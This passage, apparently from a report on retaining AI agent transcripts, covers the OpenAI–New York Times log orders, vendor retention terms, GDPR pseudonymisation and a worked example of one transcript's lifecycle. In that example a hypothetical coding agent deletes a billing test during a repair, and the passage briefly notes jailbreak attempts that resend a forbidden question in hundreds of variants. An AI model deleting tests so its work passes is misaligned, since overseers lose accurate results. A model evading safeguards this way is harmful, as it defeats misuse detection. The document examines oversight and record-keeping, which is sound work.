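OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended in October 2025, when the court approved a negotiated modification of the preservation order (Duane Morris, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, 2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, so a chat deleted in June 2025 might still have existed at Christmas. It also had to keep data from certain flagged accounts, according to Willison's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT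 data* (2025).

### The sample of 20 million conversations

By then the two sides were arguing about which stored chats the publishers' lawyers could read. The Times had first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The demand came down to 20 million, which Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy* describes as a random selection from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample left out business customers. OpenAI used a process meant to remove or mask names and other private details in the chats. It also restricted access so that the Times couldn't copy or print material not directly relevant to the case.

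OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered the company to produce the whole sample, and Stein agreed in January 2026. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* lists the safeguards Stein considered sufficient: the reduction from billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and an existing order limiting who could see the evidence. He also thought that people who voluntarily gave their conversations to OpenAI had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded.

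A search for copied articles would have intruded less on users' privacy, but it would have found only what its search terms covered. The full random sample could also show what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT. It was large enough to measure very rare behaviour, since something that happened in one chat in a million would appear about 20 times. But Wang describes the sample as coming from retained logs, so it could not include chats that OpenAI had destroyed before the preservation order.

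*OpenAI slams court order* quotes OpenAI's objection that the de-identification process was not designed to remove private information that doesn't identify anyone, such as a reporter's use of ChatGPT to prepare an article. This limit also matters for agent transcripts. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argues that a conversation can't be both complete and thoroughly anonymous. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* thought re-identification very unlikely, because only the Times' lawyers and experts would see the data. These access restrictions probably protected users more than the masking did, but that protection would end if the data leaked.

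OpenAI complied. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. If a company stores transcripts for safety reviews, opponents in an unrelated lawsuit may one day ask for them too.

### How long Anthropic and OpenAI keep data

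Businesses usually access these companies' models through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The table combines Anthropic's API terms from *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, its consumer terms from *How long do you store my data?*, and OpenAI's API documentation.

| Service | Ordinary storage | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged text and 7 years for the scores behind the flag |
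| Claude consumer accounts | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | The same for flagged chats; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training |
| OpenAI API, ordinary model requests | Up to 30 days in logs for detecting abuse | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| OpenAI API, agents service | The same logs, plus saved agent data until the customer deletes it | Zero retention is not available |

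Anthropic can keep a classifier's scores for five years after the text of the conversation is gone. An investigator in the fourth year might learn that the classifier had flagged a conversation but have no way to find out what anyone had written.

Some businesses have negotiated zero data retention, under which the AI company stores no prompts or answers once it has processed a request. The customer can still keep full transcripts, and should do so if it runs agents that could do damage. Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models if it gives written notice. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then read flagged content.

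### Anthropic's thirty-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as Anthropic had already found with compromised accounts. These include espionage and extortion campaigns, and attempts to get a forbidden question answered by sending hundreds of slightly different versions of it.

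To limit the intrusion on privacy, Anthropic doesn't let its staff read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. Software records every access in a log that the reviewers can't change. A log like this would help any company show a regulator that its reviewers read only what they needed.

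Customers still objected to the retention rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that it overrode zero-retention agreements they had already signed. Two days after the rule took effect, Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that storing proprietary data would violate the GDPR. That claim is too strong, because the GDPR covers personal data, not trade secrets, and doesn't forbid storing data for thirty days.

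Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes more specific objections. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Other rules restrict who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, so an Anthropic reviewer might not be allowed to open a transcript that needs checking.

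OpenAI took a different approach in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more with OpenAI.

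About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse, and the customer's staff review whatever it flags. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn and offered eligible customers temporary zero retention until then. Willing's headline overstates this change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed thirty-day retention as the default in November, including for the new Claude Fable 5.2.

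Letting customers store their own transcripts works well when credentials are stolen, because the customer has good reason to investigate. It is a poor way to catch a customer who is misusing the model, because that customer receives the warning and controls the evidence. It would also slow a search across many customers. Anthropic could check eleven months of its contractors' unfiltered conversations because it held the text. If its filters failed for a thousand businesses that stored their own data, Anthropic would have to ask each of them for help.

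Anthropic's rule only gives automated systems time to connect related requests, so a company that wants to investigate its own agents months later has to keep its own copies of the transcripts.

### Coded names, redaction and summaries

A company can often reduce the privacy risk and keep a transcript useful, but the legal effect depends on the method. Article 4 of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can link it to a person without additional information, which is stored separately. For example, a company can replace each customer's name with a code and lock away the list of codes.

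| Method | Position under the GDPR | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Coded names with a separate key | Still personal data for the company, but the law recognises it as a safeguard | Small, since an authorised person can look up whom to warn |
| Redacted names with no key | Anonymous only if nobody could reasonably identify the person from the rest | No way to warn victims or replay the run exactly |
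| Summary only | Still personal data if it describes an identifiable person | No way to check the summary or answer a new question |

Replacing names with codes may not be enough to protect people who write freely about their lives. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the New York Times soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches about her town and people with her surname. An agent's transcript may also contain a person's emails and calendar, which would make removing names even less effective.

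Replacing names with codes (pseudonymisation) can make it easier to share transcripts with outside evaluators. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. If an evaluator doesn't have the key that links codes to names and has no realistic way to identify anyone, the GDPR may not apply to its copy. The GDPR still applies to the company because it has the key, and the company must tell people in advance who may receive their data.

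None of these methods would satisfy an order to preserve complete logs, because the company would have destroyed part of the evidence. A summary might also fall short of the AI Act's logging duties if it omitted the events that mattered. For most transcripts, coded names are the best compromise after the first few weeks. The company can destroy the key once it no longer expects to need to contact anyone. If it then can't tell whose data is whose, Article 11 of the GDPR generally excuses it from identifying people just to answer their requests.

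### One transcript from creation to deletion

Suppose the login company has customers in the United States and Germany, and its coding agent opened five customers' records to test its repair. The company keeps transcripts from high-authority agents for a year.

| Date | Event | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The agent repairs the login page and deletes the billing test | Stores the full text and schedules its deletion for 11 January 2028 |
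| 12 January | The monitor flags the deleted test | Makes a copy with coded names for reviewers |
| 19 January | A reviewer confirms the problem, and the restored test reveals a billing fault | Corrects the bills and pauses deletion of related transcripts |
| 2 April | An American business that was overcharged threatens to sue | Places the transcript under legal hold |
| 20 April | A German customer, whose record the agent had opened, asks for erasure | Has until 20 May to respond |
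| 11 January 2028 | The normal storage period ends | Keeps the transcript because of the hold |
| 14 March 2028 | The business settles its claim | Lifts the hold and deletes the transcript |

The German customer's erasure request is the hardest step. She has nothing to do with the dispute, which concerns the deleted test and the wrong bills. The company can remove her details from the reviewers' copy immediately, but its lawyers may want to leave the original untouched in case the other side accuses them of altering evidence. They can rely on the exception for legal claims only if they need her record for that purpose. If they do, the company should let only the lawyers see the original, and tell her why it is keeping it and that she can complain to a regulator. If both sides agree that her record is irrelevant, the company should mask it without waiting for a settlement.

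When the hold ends, the company deletes the original, the reviewers' copy and any copies the lawyers made, and lets the backups expire on a fixed date. It can keep the run's metadata and a note of who deleted the transcript and when, as long as neither includes the customers' details.

If the German customer had asked on 13 January, before anyone knew about the billing fault, the company would have had no legal claim to justify keeping her record and should have masked it in every copy. The lawyers would have lost nothing important, because the transcript would still show the engineer's instruction, the deleted test and the time of each action.
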